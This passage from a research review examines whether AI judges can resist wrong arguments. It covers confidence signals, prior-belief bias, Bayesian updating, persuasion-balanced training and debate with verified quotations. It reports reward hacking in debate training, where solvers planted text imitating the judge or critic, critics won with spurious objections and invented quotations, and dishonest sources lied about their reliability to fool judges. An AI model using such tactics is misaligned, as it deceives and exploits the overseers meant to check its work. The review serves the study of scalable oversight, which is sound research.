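| Llama 3.2-3B | 9.1 | 15.6 |

The effect of asking for a score depended heavily on the other pressures. On the factual questions, it hardly changed GPT-4o mini's resistance when there were no added tactics (84.0 without a score, 82.9 with one). But when a system prompt also told the model that it had little confirmation bias, its resistance fell from 85.3 to 36.1.

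Huang and colleagues offer three possible explanations, which could all be true. Stating a score may expose and amplify the model's hidden doubts. The score may be only loosely connected to what the model has learned, so stating it doesn't strengthen the answer. Or the extra task of producing it may interfere with whatever helps the model maintain its answer. They didn't test these explanations against one another.

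The resistance score counts a question that the model got wrong from the start as one on which the model resisted, so asking for confidence can change the score just by changing the model's first answers. Every message defended a wrong answer, so we don't know whether models that stated their confidence would also have accepted more valid corrections.

Huang and colleagues also didn't test the confidence rule, because they didn't tell the models to demand a stronger argument when their confidence scores were high. The scores might have been useful for this, since lower initial confidence predicted a switch. Answers that later changed began with an average confidence of 4.2 out of 5, which fell with each message until the model switched. Answers that never changed kept high scores.

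Huang and colleagues recommend measuring uncertainty separately from generating the answer. For example, a separate copy of the judge could rate its confidence before seeing any arguments, and a program could then block changes to answers rated above a cutoff, without showing the judge the score. They didn't test this, but they did test instructions and fine-tuning meant to increase resistance, and the results varied widely between models.

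### Signs that a verdict will change

Researchers can also measure a judge's confidence from its output probabilities, as Kumaran and colleagues did, rather than asking the judge to state it. But *Jagged Judges* notes that many commercial providers no longer reveal these probabilities, and that reasoning models deliberate before giving a verdict. Models' stated confidence also tends to be too high.

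*Jagged Judges* compared three other signals, all measured before any pressure. Jury agreement was the size of the majority when nine models judged the same item. Repeat consistency was how often a judge gave the same verdict when asked again. Position consistency was whether its verdict stayed the same when two opposing arguments swapped places.

The table shows how strongly each signal predicted which verdicts would change. The numbers are average rank correlations, ignoring sign, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the signal put the items in exactly the right order.

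| Signal | Mild doubt | Invented consensus | Adaptive persuader | All types of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jury agreement | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Repeat consistency | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Position consistency | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

Greater jury agreement was associated with fewer changes in all 84 combinations of task, scale and pressure, although the relationship was almost zero in one. *Jagged Judges* suggests that capable models disagree about items that are ambiguous or contested. Repeat consistency was a weaker signal, but it needs only one model. Stated confidence wasn't tested, so we can't say how it would compare.

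A jury could provide the cutoff for the confidence rule, with unanimous verdicts treated as final and the rest open to argument. But these correlations only show which verdicts will change, and the rule depends on knowing which are wrong. Models with similar training can agree on the same mistake, which would then become final. Whether a verdict survives one kind of pressure is also a weak predictor of whether it survives another. The items that changed under the adaptive persuader overlapped only modestly with those that changed under scripted pressure, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.40.

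Carro and colleagues found that being outnumbered can matter more than confidence. They gave judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, either a correct or a mistaken general belief about a topic, had them read a debate, and then let them discuss it in groups of three. When groups didn't have to reach a consensus, 25% of judges in the minority changed their answers, compared with 8% of those in the majority.

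Minority judges who switched had been slightly less confident than those who didn't (77.8 against 80.8). But minority judges with correct beliefs switched more often than those with mistaken ones (29.3% against 21.1%), though chance could explain this difference. They did so even though they were more confident and faced less confident majorities. When the groups contained different models, judges in a correct minority switched less often than those in a mistaken one. In groups of seven, the difference between the mixed-model and identical-model results was statistically significant.

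### When beliefs affect how strong an argument seems

To follow the Bayesian rule, a judge has to assess the argument separately from its own confidence and then combine the two. If it discounts an argument because it disbelieves the conclusion, it counts its confidence twice. Suppose a judge is 80% sure of its answer, which gives odds of 4 to 1, and hears a counterargument with a likelihood ratio of 6. It should switch, because its answer now has only a 40% chance of being right. If disagreement leads it to give the argument a ratio of 3 instead, it will keep its answer, believing it is still 57% likely to be right.

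*Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of bias in all 15 models tested. The models rated how persuasive arguments were on a scale from 1 to 7. In one example, "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" scored 1, and the same sentence with "cannot" scored 6. Neither gives evidence, and human raters scored both 1. For harmful claims and misinformation, reversing a claim to match what models learn in training raised its average score by as much as 3.4 points. Some bare assertions outscored well-crafted arguments for the other side.

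The researchers tried four prompts, including one that told the models to judge the rhetoric whether or not they agreed with it. None removed the bias for harmful claims or misinformation, and explicit instructions to be independent made it worse in 35–43% of conditions. In 88% of the failures the researchers analyzed, the model identified the argument's lack of evidence but still gave it a high score.

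True claims might deserve higher scores, so Zahraei and colleagues also tested beliefs that couldn't be true or false. They invented a person, Dr. Soriel Anvik, and trained a small model, OLMo-3 7B, on 1,002 documents praising him. Its rating for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, while its rating for a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on critical documents had the opposite effect. These individual shifts were much larger than the average shifts, which were about 1 to 1.7 points. The results still show that the bias favors whatever beliefs training has instilled.

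Models also favored the true side when they judged debates in which both speeches had identical structures. On harmful claims, Gemma-2-9B scored the debater defending the true side 2.22 points higher, and GPT-4o mini scored that debater 2.05 points higher. The gap for OLMo-3 7B was only 0.36 points, but it grew to 2.86 when the model had to explain its reasoning.

Whether this is a fault depends on the judge's task. A judge that must decide which answer is true should use what it already knows, as long as it counts that knowledge only once. But the judge may seem good at evaluating arguments when it is mostly repeating its prior answer. If that answer is wrong, the judge will mark down the argument that could have corrected it.

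In many other experiments, models abandon correct answers. These results may differ because nobody was challenging the models here, and because training covers claims about bleach and vaccines especially heavily. A model might rate an opposing argument poorly when grading it and still give in to a user who makes the same argument in conversation. To find out, researchers would have to test the same models on the same arguments in both settings.

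### Combining confidence and evidence

A judge with a reliable confidence level and a fair view of the argument still has to combine them correctly. *AutoDiscovery* (2025), which describes a system for automated scientific research, reports a case where GPT-4o failed to do so. GPT-4o began with a belief of 0.96 in the hypothesis that health strongly predicts lifespan. After the researchers showed it 25 statements supporting the hypothesis and 25 contradicting it, its belief fell to 0.51, about where it would be if it had started out neutral.

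When the system instead calculated the update itself from the first belief and GPT-4o's view of the evidence, it got 0.74, about halfway between the two. Under the odds formula, evidence that cancels out exactly should have left the belief at 0.96, so even 0.74 may be too low. This test covered one hypothesis, but the drop in belief resembles Gemma's overreaction to opposing advice.

Models can also give later evidence too little weight. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) had models decide whether to convict a defendant over three rounds of evidence. The large models' beliefs correlated moderately with the Bayesian answer, but models discounted weak evidence that contradicted stronger earlier evidence. Telling them to follow Bayes' theorem didn't eliminate the errors. Large models accurately followed other updating rules when the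 prompt wrote them as equations, but small models did so inconsistently.

Greater capability seems to help. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested five families of models that had received only their initial training and found that larger and more capable models updated their beliefs more consistently with the theorem. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, 2026) found that models generally violated Bayes' rule when updating from information in a prompt, but improved drastically when they could reason at length and run code, closely approximating even answers that have no exact formula.

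Training might help too. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) defines factual sycophancy as moving further toward a user's belief than its value as evidence justifies. It proposes reducing this without preventing warranted updates, which it says will probably require targeted training. Training a model to apply Bayes' theorem wouldn't be enough by itself, because correct arithmetic still gives a wrong result when the inputs are wrong.

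## Can judges be told or trained to resist wrong arguments?

Instructions and training can make some model judges much harder to argue out of a correct answer. Training a model only to resist also teaches it to reject corrections, so later methods reward it both for accepting right answers and for rejecting wrong ones. In some tests these methods have made models better at telling the two apart, but on difficult questions a trained model still gave up most of its correct answers. For people, the best-known preparation is inoculation, and researchers disagree about whether it improves judgment or only makes people more suspicious.

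### Telling a model to keep its correct answers

Huang and colleagues tried a simple defense, a system prompt that told models to keep correct answers even when they met persuasive arguments. They also fine-tuned each model, training it further on a small set of examples. They drew 500 cases for each model from nearly 9,500 in which a model had abandoned a correct answer, and used 400 for training and 100 for testing. The training examples taught the model to identify the rhetorical tactic and keep its answer.

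The table gives resistance scores, where 100 means the model never abandoned a correct answer. The last column shows how often the fine-tuned model answered correctly before any persuasion.

| Model | No defense | Instruction | Fine-tuning | Initial accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 | 94.2% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.4 | 92.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7 | 72.1 | 79.3 | 91.9% |
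| Qwen 2.5-72B | 33.1 | 59.5 | 63.1 | 92.0% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 13.1 | 39.2 | 13.7 | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 9.1 | 24.5 | 11.5 | 92.1% |

The instruction tripled Llama 3.3-70B's score but hardly changed Qwen 2.5-7B's. Fine-tuning made GPT-4o mini almost never change its answers but barely helped either Llama model, even though each was trained on its own failures. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training, their architecture or the small number of examples could explain the difference. The training method could also explain it, because they fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service and the open models with QLoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters.

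Scores varied widely by subject. With the instruction, Llama 3.3-70B scored about 62 on factual questions and 43 on medical ones, but only 9 on hate speech. Some of the reported averages are also doubtful because they don't match the paper's breakdown by subject and tactic. The breakdown gives GPT-4o mini an average of about 90 with the instruction, not 95. It gives Qwen 2.5-7B about 33 with no defense, 36 with the instruction and 41 after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning may have helped that model more than the reported averages suggest.

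Most models lost little knowledge in fine-tuning. But some lost much of their gain from it when they also had to rate their confidence. Fine-tuned Mistral's score fell from 79.3 to 51.2, and Qwen 2.5-72B's from 63.1 to 33.9.

Because every argument in this test defended a wrong answer, a model that never changed its answer would score 100. Fine-tuned GPT-4o mini abandoned almost no correct answers under these conditions, but we don't know whether anyone could still correct its mistakes. Training and testing also used the same kinds of message, so the scores don't show how the models would respond to an unfamiliar tactic.

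The instruction to maintain correct answers also doesn't identify which answers are correct, so the judge can follow it only by keeping the answers it believes are correct.

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, tried a more even-handed instruction and measured switches from correct to wrong answers and from wrong to correct ones. They told Llama 3.1-8B to be cautious and critical, to accept correct information and to avoid being swayed by information that might be wrong. After the model's first answer, they sent it three messages arguing for a plausible wrong answer if it had been correct, or for the right answer if it had been wrong.

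On the difficult academic questions of MMLU-Pro, the model gave up 96.7% of its correct answers without the instruction and 94.8% with it. The instruction helped more on SALAD-Bench, a set of safety questions, where the model became better at telling right arguments from wrong ones. It corrected 87% of its wrong answers, up from 72%, but still gave up 81% of its correct ones, down from 94%.

Smaller models often change their answers even when they are given no argument. Across seven open models, repeating the wrong answer overturned 76% of correct answers, slightly more than messages that cited evidence (74%). The content of the message mattered more for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which abandoned 32% of their correct answers after repetition and 41% after messages that cited evidence. Telling a model to weigh evidence carefully may do little if repetition alone can change its answer.

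### Rewarding acceptance as well as resistance

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had already built a training method that penalizes stubbornness. Persuasion-balanced training generates conversations between two models and uses questions with known answers to decide which replies were better. It works as follows:

1. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1-8B, answer a trivia question separately. The researchers kept these first answers independent because a model that saw the other's answer generally adopted it.
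2. The models take turns as persuader and listener. Different instructions tell the persuader to use logic, emotion or credibility, and tell the listener to be accepting or resistant. The system generates a reply under each instruction, so one question produces a branching tree of conversations. A branch ends when the models agree or after four turns.
3. The system scores each reply. A reply earns a point if its answer is right, plus the scores of all the replies that follow from it. One that says only "I disagree" earns no point of its own, but it scores 2 if two correct answers follow.
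4. The system compares replies that branch from the same point and give different answers. The higher-scoring reply becomes the preferred one.
5. The researchers discard some examples of resistance, which are more common, to balance them with examples of acceptance. They train the model to imitate the preferred replies, then apply direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes each preferred reply more likely relative to its rival.

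A preferred reply can therefore reject a wrong answer or accept a right one. For comparison, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also trained some models only to resist persuasion and others only to accept it.

They tested the models on new trivia conversations. In half, the model had answered correctly and the other speaker pushed a wrong answer. In the rest, the model had answered incorrectly and the other speaker pushed the right answer. These are the results for Llama 3.1-70B, which learned from the smaller models' conversations.

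| Training | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers fixed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Resist-only training made this model worse both at keeping correct answers and at fixing wrong ones, and the results varied widely between runs. In another test, some of these runs turned out to have taught it to refuse to answer. The smaller models show the expected trade-off more clearly. After resist-only training, Mistral 7B kept 65% of its correct answers, up from 25%, but fixed only 22% of its wrong ones, down from 66%. Balanced training gave all three models their best overall accuracy.

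A test made up entirely of wrong arguments would have favored resist-only training, the wrong method. On a set of misinformation, the untrained 70B model adopted the false claim 60.8% of the time, compared with 15.1% after resist-only training and 22.7% after balanced training.

If we count every correct answer not kept as a harmful switch, balanced training raised the 70B model's *d′* from about 0.4 to 1.3, so it did much more than shift the model's threshold for switching. But a judge that started at 80% accuracy and switched at the trained model's rates would still fall to 78% if it met an opposing argument on every question. At the untrained model's rates, it would fall to 56%. Hearing opposing arguments improves the trained judge's accuracy only if it starts below about 78%.

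Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also found that the trained 8B model switched when it rated the rival answer as more plausible than its own. The probabilities it gave to the two answers were enough alone to predict its decision about 96% of the time. The analysis also included how confident each speaker sounded, how much the untrained model's answers varied, and whether the rival answer was correct, but none of these factors was significant.

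This resembles the confidence rule, and it explains why the method can work without teaching the model to find flaws in an argument. It also suggests a limit, since a model can compare the plausibility of two trivia answers if it has read about both, but the comparison is less useful when it knows little about either.

Balanced training also helped when two models had to agree on an answer. Without this training, a 70B model paired with an 8B model gave a joint accuracy 8.7 percentage points lower when the larger model spoke first, because it was then also the first to face the other's argument. Balanced training of the larger model removed most of this gap and raised the pair's average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2%.

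### A harder test of balanced training

Tan and colleagues extended the idea to MMLU-Pro and SALAD-Bench. They trained Llama 3.1-8B on half the questions and tested it on the rest. GPT-4o mini wrote the ideal replies, which refuted misleading messages and accepted corrections. They trained one version of the model on only the refutations and another on both kinds of reply. In the table, *d′* is calculated from the two switch rates.

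| Questions | Training | Harmful switches | Helpful switches | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | None | 96.7% | 98.7% | 0.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Resist only | 6.6% | 14.4% | 0.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Balanced | 73.5% | 89.4% | 0.6 |
| Safety | None | 94.2% | 71.7% | −1.0 |
| Safety | Resist only | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.2 |
| Safety | Balanced | 14.0% | 70.3% | 1.6 |

On MMLU-Pro, resist-only training raised the switching threshold but did not change discrimination. Balanced training improved discrimination slightly, but the model still abandoned nearly three quarters of its correct answers. It had answered only 37.5% of the questions correctly before being challenged. If balanced training teaches a model to compare how plausible two answers seem, a model that knows so few of the answers has little basis for the comparison. Three consecutive messages supporting a plausible wrong answer may also be harder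 to resist than the single challenge in the trivia test.

The safety results are far better, though they may not show skill at judging arguments. The right answer to a safety question is always the safe one, and both kinds of training made the model better at recognizing it, raising its accuracy before any persuasion from 72% to about 90%. A model that has learned to prefer the safe option will accept or reject an argument based on which option it supports, without evaluating the argument itself.

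Which training is better depends on how often the judge's first answer is right. If every answer is challenged, as in this test, the model would finish with 63% accuracy on MMLU-Pro without training, 43% after resist-only training and 66% after balanced training. The resist-only model did worst there because most of its first answers were wrong and it wouldn't change them. On the safety questions, the figures are 24%, 90% and 84%. The resist-only model did best there because its first answers were already right on 90% of questions and it rarely changed them.

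Newer versions of these models still need such training. Llama 3.1-8B gave up 94% of its correct safety answers, compared with 81% for its predecessor, and newer versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen 7B were also easier to mislead than older ones. Tan and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences made the newer versions more agreeable. They tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the trend may not have continued.

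### Training a judge to consider the source

A judge can also learn to consider how reliable a challenger is. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, argue that ordinary training against sycophancy can't teach this. Such training often rewards a model for resisting pressure that comes without reasons and for accepting a challenge that comes with them, whether or not the source is reliable. The model can then learn how readily to give way without learning which challengers are reliable.

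They tested this on Qwen 2.5-7B by varying how much the training rewarded acceptance. With no reward for it, the model never followed a reliable source, and 85% of the time it rejected a useless one that was no more accurate than a coin toss. With the greatest reward, it followed the reliable source 97% of the time and never rejected the useless one. The untrained model could tell the two sources apart to some extent, following the reliable one 67% of the time and rejecting the useless one 52% of the time. No reward setting preserved that ability well. The objection doesn't apply directly to persuasion-balanced training, which favors replies that lead to right answers.

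Yang and Yeung instead taught the model the Bayesian rule for advice, under which it should switch answers only if the source is more likely to be right than the model's own answer is. They gave the model clues with stated reliabilities, from which they could calculate how sure it should be of its answer. A source then asserted the opposite answer and stated its own reliability.

| Method | Correct decisions |
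|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| Instruction stating the rule | 72% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 46% |
| Training to imitate correct decisions | 50% |
| Training to prefer correct decisions over wrong ones | 84% |

Imitation failed even though it used the same correct responses as the successful method. The model apparently had to learn from the contrast between right and wrong decisions. After that training, its threshold for deferring to a source was about 75% reliability when it should have been 60% confident in its own answer, and 89% when it should have been 90% confident. The threshold was too high at the low end, but it rose with the model's confidence, as the rule requires. Llama 3.1-8B learned the rule about equally well.

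The trained model also gave less weight to prestige. When a "senior expert" had a stated accuracy of 50%, the model kept its answer 85% of the time, compared with 44% before training. It still gave too little weight to an anonymous commenter with a stated accuracy of 90%. It could use accuracy stated as a percentage, but not in phrases such as "3 of 4 comparable cases".

A dishonest source can defeat this defense by lying about its reliability. When an independent audit contradicted the source's own figure, the trained model made the decision that fit the audit only 25% of the time, compared with 46% for the untrained model. The training had therefore made the model easier to fool with a false reliability figure. Such a judge would be safe to use only if someone other than the arguer supplied that figure. The sources gave no reasons for their answers, so this experiment doesn't show whether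 the training would still work if a source argued for its answer.

### Preparing people for misleading arguments

Psychologists have tried to train people to resist persuasion since the early 1960s, when William McGuire proposed exposing them to weakened attacks on their beliefs. He called this inoculation, because a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened virus. He tested it on beliefs that people rarely hear questioned, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. Some participants read arguments for the belief, while others read arguments against it together with refutations. The second group held on to the belief better when a stronger attack came, even if the attack used arguments they hadn't seen refuted.

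Like Huang and colleagues' test of fine-tuned models, these experiments measured resistance alone, since the attacks always opposed a belief that nearly everyone accepted.

Recent games and short videos teach the common tricks of misinformation instead of refuting particular claims. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalyzed five earlier studies of two such games, Go Viral! and Bad News. When the true and false news items were comparable, players became more likely to call any item false but no better at telling true from false, which in the terms used for judges is a shift in threshold. The main reply, a larger meta-analysis by Simchon and colleagues, found that discrimination improved.

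Even if Simchon and colleagues are right, the games prepare people for a different task. Players have no stake in the news items they rate, and the items can't respond to their doubts. A judge in a consultancy has an answer to defend, and the arguer can tailor its case to the judge's questions. Recognizing an emotional appeal or a false dilemma also won't help much against a calm argument built on a false but plausible claim.

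Incentives are a weaker intervention because they encourage people to try harder without teaching them anything. Incentives did not stop Claude from misleading the quiz takers in the study by Liu and colleagues.

Practice with feedback might do more. A judge could hear arguments on questions with known answers, decide each one, and then be told the correct answer. If the arguments supported true and false answers equally often, the judge would learn how often a convincing case was wrong, which it needs to know to estimate a likelihood ratio. Researchers would have to test the judges on new questions afterward to show that the practice improved their judgment.

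### When the arguer is trained too

All of these defenses were tested against arguers that had not learned to defeat them. In *Jagged Judges*, an arguer that merely adapted to the judge's replies overturned far more verdicts than one that followed a script. Training can make an arguer even more effective, because it can learn from thousands of attempts.

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, trained three small models to persuade other models of false facts. They trained each persuader to prefer messages that had succeeded over messages that had failed. The trained persuaders generally became more effective and used a wider range of tactics. No single tactic worked best for every kind of fact, which makes it harder to defend a judge by teaching it to recognize a fixed list of tricks.

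Debate training rewards an arguer each time it convinces the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, using only the approval of a weaker judge model as its reward. The judge stayed the same throughout. As training continued, the judge approved more solutions, but fewer of them were correct. Most solutions eventually included text made to look as if it came from the judge or the critic, and the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

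Adding a trained critic, without changing the judge, largely prevented this. The critic argued that each solution was wrong, and the judge's accuracy stayed at about its earlier level for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and then held steady instead of falling.

But the critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. Limiting criticisms to 150 words or fewer prevented this, but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will normally end with arguers exploiting the judge unless something restrains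 them.

Instructing the arguer did not work as a substitute for such restraints. One critic had instructions to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws, but training rewarded it for convincing the judge that solutions were wrong. By the end of training, it behaved just like a critic instructed to attack.

A jury of different models might be harder to exploit than one judge. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical argument for this by Voudouris and colleagues, but none of the model juries that Carro's team tested was significantly more accurate after a debate. The debaters had no special training, so the experiment doesn't show whether a jury would resist specially trained debaters for longer than one judge would.

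Kenton and colleagues' judge had no training in resistance, so we don't know how long a judge with such training would keep resisting wrong arguments. Their results do suggest that an overly stubborn judge may make honest arguers harder to train. When the researchers rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They suspect that the judge was too stubborn or its verdicts too noisy for the critic to learn much.

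Second, a judge that doesn't examine the evidence encourages the critic to make it up. In one experiment, the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then routinely invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them even though it could read the solution. Letting the solver reply restored much of the lost accuracy.

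## Does evidence the judge can check prevent wrong switches?

Checkable evidence can prevent wrong switches if arguers for false answers have trouble producing it. In one experiment, a model judge was more accurate when arguers could show it verified quotations than when they could only argue. In another, judges that could check a few facts made more mistakes than judges that could check none. Most judges in this research didn't start with a firm answer, so we have to infer the effect on wrong switches from their final verdicts.

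An arguer can write a confident case for almost any answer, but the facts limit what it can show. Suppose a judge believes that a program works, and an arguer claims that it has a bug. The judge can ask for an input on which the program fails. If the program works, no such input exists, so the judge keeps its correct answer. The judge can still make a helpful switch when there is a bug, because the arguer can then show the failure. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of model judges that use tools, describes interpreters, solvers and checking programs that make such tests possible for code, reasoning and mathematics.

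Requiring evidence the judge can check helps less when the judge correctly believes that a program is faulty. An arguer can still show the program passing many tests, as faulty programs often do. Quotations have a similar weakness. Checking a quotation proves only that the words appear in the text, and those words may seem to support a false answer.

### Quotations marked as genuine

The first experiments with quotations were discouraging. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Writers backed each argument with one to three passages from the story. The judges, 194 people recruited online, had 90 seconds per question and access to the whole story. They could click on a passage to go to its place in the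 text.

On the largest group of questions, people were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with passages added, and 71.7% with both passages and arguments. The order was the same for the other questions. Each extra passage for an answer raised the share of people who chose it by 2.8 percentage points when they saw passages without arguments, and by 4.2 points when they saw both.

These writers did not respond to each other, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of rebuttals. The study used 16 judges, selected for their accuracy in a pilot, who had up to five minutes per decision and could decline to answer. They were right 74.8% of the time with the story and passages, and 72.2% when they also read the arguments and rebuttals, a difference that was not statistically significant.

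A genuine passage gives a judge no reason to switch if it fits both answers equally well. One of the questions was about the main concern of an alien ship that was carrying off a group of humans. The correct answer was delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters, who don't appear in the story. Both writers quoted the same line, in which the ship's machine worries that its masters will be displeased if the humans arrive damaged.

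Two later experiments hid the story from the judge, who could see only the parts the arguers quoted. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited mainly student debaters from New York University and also tested GPT-4 as an arguer. Their software highlighted exact quotations. On average, the debates between people revealed 3.5% of the story. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo argue, using the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each argument. Their software marked only quotations that matched the story as verified, and they told judges to trust only those.

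| Experiment | Judge | Arguers | Debate | Consultancy | No arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | not tested |
| Michael and colleagues | People | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | not tested |
| Khan and colleagues | People | GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language model | GPT-4 Turbo | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Arguers could use verified quotations in both debate and consultancy, so the gap between the two reflects the value of an opponent. Genuine quotations offer little protection when one side chooses them all. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Human consultants also quoted more of the story than two debaters combined, at 402 new characters per round compared with 362. Khan and colleagues found that a model judge became less accurate as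 consultants grew more persuasive, and more accurate as debaters did. These results fit Glazer and Rubinstein's warning that a true fact is weaker evidence when an interested party selects it.

Both teams read the wrong verdicts to find their causes. A verdict could have several causes, so the percentages don't add up to 100.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Michael: consultancy | Michael: debate | Khan: consultancy | Khan: debate |
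|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer | 52% | n/a | 74% | n/a |
| Arguer for the correct answer used evidence poorly | 20% | 46% | 13% | 67% |
| Judge missed or misread something important | 20% | 38% | 11% | 25% |
| Correct answer was hard to show by quotation | not counted | not counted | 5% | 26% |
| Correct answer required large inferences beyond the text | 8% | 4% | 4% | 14% |

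The usual problem in consultancy was that a consultant defending the wrong answer could leave out the quotation that would have disproved it. A judge who asked for contrary evidence and received none couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding it or none existed. In debate, an opponent could supply the missing quotation, but often failed to find it or chose a weaker one.

In 26% of the debate errors in Khan and colleagues' study, the correct answer was hard to show by quotation. If a judge started with the wrong answer to such a question, this defense would probably keep it from correcting the mistake, because the judge would refuse to switch without a decisive quotation.

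Few of these judges started with a correct answer they could be argued out of. The stories were fiction, so people could hardly guess what had happened in them. In 91% of debates, Michael and colleagues' judges started by giving each answer a 45–55% chance of being right. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people who saw no arguments scored 60%, and guessing would have scored 50%. Arguers misled some of the judges in both experiments, but misleading an undecided judge is easier than overturning an answer the judge has good reason to believe.

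Khan and colleagues also tested debate and consultancy without the quotation tool, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. In both, the judge was least accurate when the arguers could not quote, more accurate when they could argue and quote, and most accurate when they could only quote. They explain that an arguer for the wrong answer can lie more easily without quotations, and that any free text helps it persuade.

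This is the most direct evidence that verified quotations help a judge, though the comparison didn't include human judges. It also suggests a stricter defense, in which the judge looks at the evidence and ignores the commentary. Readers in the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues also did best with passages alone, although the arguments made only a small difference. Quotations alone might work badly when someone has to explain how the evidence fits together.

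### A limited number of fact checks

With a quotation tool, the arguer chooses the evidence, but a judge that can ask its own questions could, in principle, check the claims that matter most. An experiment that a researcher posted to an online forum in 2026 tested this with fictional worlds, so that the judges couldn't know the answers from training.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-length descriptions of three invented continents, with their governments, histories and unresolved problems. The researcher then generated 106 questions, each of which required combining several facts and had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened the economy of a state called the Ossene Compact relative to its rival, the Taran Confederacy.

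Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, both with access to the description, debated each question three times. Each debate had three rounds, with one statement from each side per round. The judges were another copy of Llama 3.3 70B and the much smaller Llama 3 8B. They read the finished debates without seeing the description, but could send a limited number of queries to another copy of the 70B model that had access to it. Each query had to ask whether the description supported a particular assertion, and the model replied "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

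The table shows how often the debater defending the wrong answer won.

| Queries allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Each figure for zero to five queries comes from 318 debates. The 70B judge was wrong in about six of them with no queries and about 30 with two, so at least 24 verdicts went from right to wrong when the judge could check facts. The 8B judge also did worse with two queries, but chance could explain its smaller losses with one or five.

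The researcher read debates that a judge had decided correctly without queries but wrongly with them, and found two main problems. In the first, the judge asked about a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater, and the model holding the text rejected it. For example, a judge asked whether the text stated that a body called the Directorate had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron without dispute. According to the text, the Directorate had paid, but the text didn't mention whether anyone had disputed the penalty. The model answered "no" when "not addressed" would have been accurate. A judge could easily conclude from this that the Directorate had not paid. This problem accounted for about 60% of the 70B judge's new errors.

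In the second kind of error, the judge asked about a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and took the confirmation as a reason to believe that debater's conclusion. This could happen in the question about the blockade, where the dishonest debater argued that the Compact had lost its supply of eastern tin. A judge that checked this and received a "yes" would have learned nothing about which state came out ahead, because the honest debater's case was that losing the tin had pushed the Compact into a successful iron industry. About 80% of the 8B judge's new errors were of this kind.

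The 70B judge's perfect score with 20 queries is encouraging, but it comes from only 39 debates, which is too few to establish that 20 queries are better than none. A judge that was wrong 1.9% of the time, the same rate as with no queries, would get through 39 debates without a mistake nearly half the time. One that was wrong 5.3% of the time, as this judge was with five queries, would do so about 12% of the time. The 8B judge has no score for 20 queries because it ran out of room in its input when it asked many questions.

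The 70B judge also had little room to improve. It was right in 98% of debates with no queries, which left only six mistakes to correct and 312 correct verdicts that could be changed to wrong ones. Limited checks might help more in debates where the dishonest side often wins, though they didn't help the 8B judge, which was wrong in almost a fifth of debates without them. The researcher suggested that a better fact-checker might also reduce the first problem, but ran out of money for computing before testing this.

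### Full access to sources and tools

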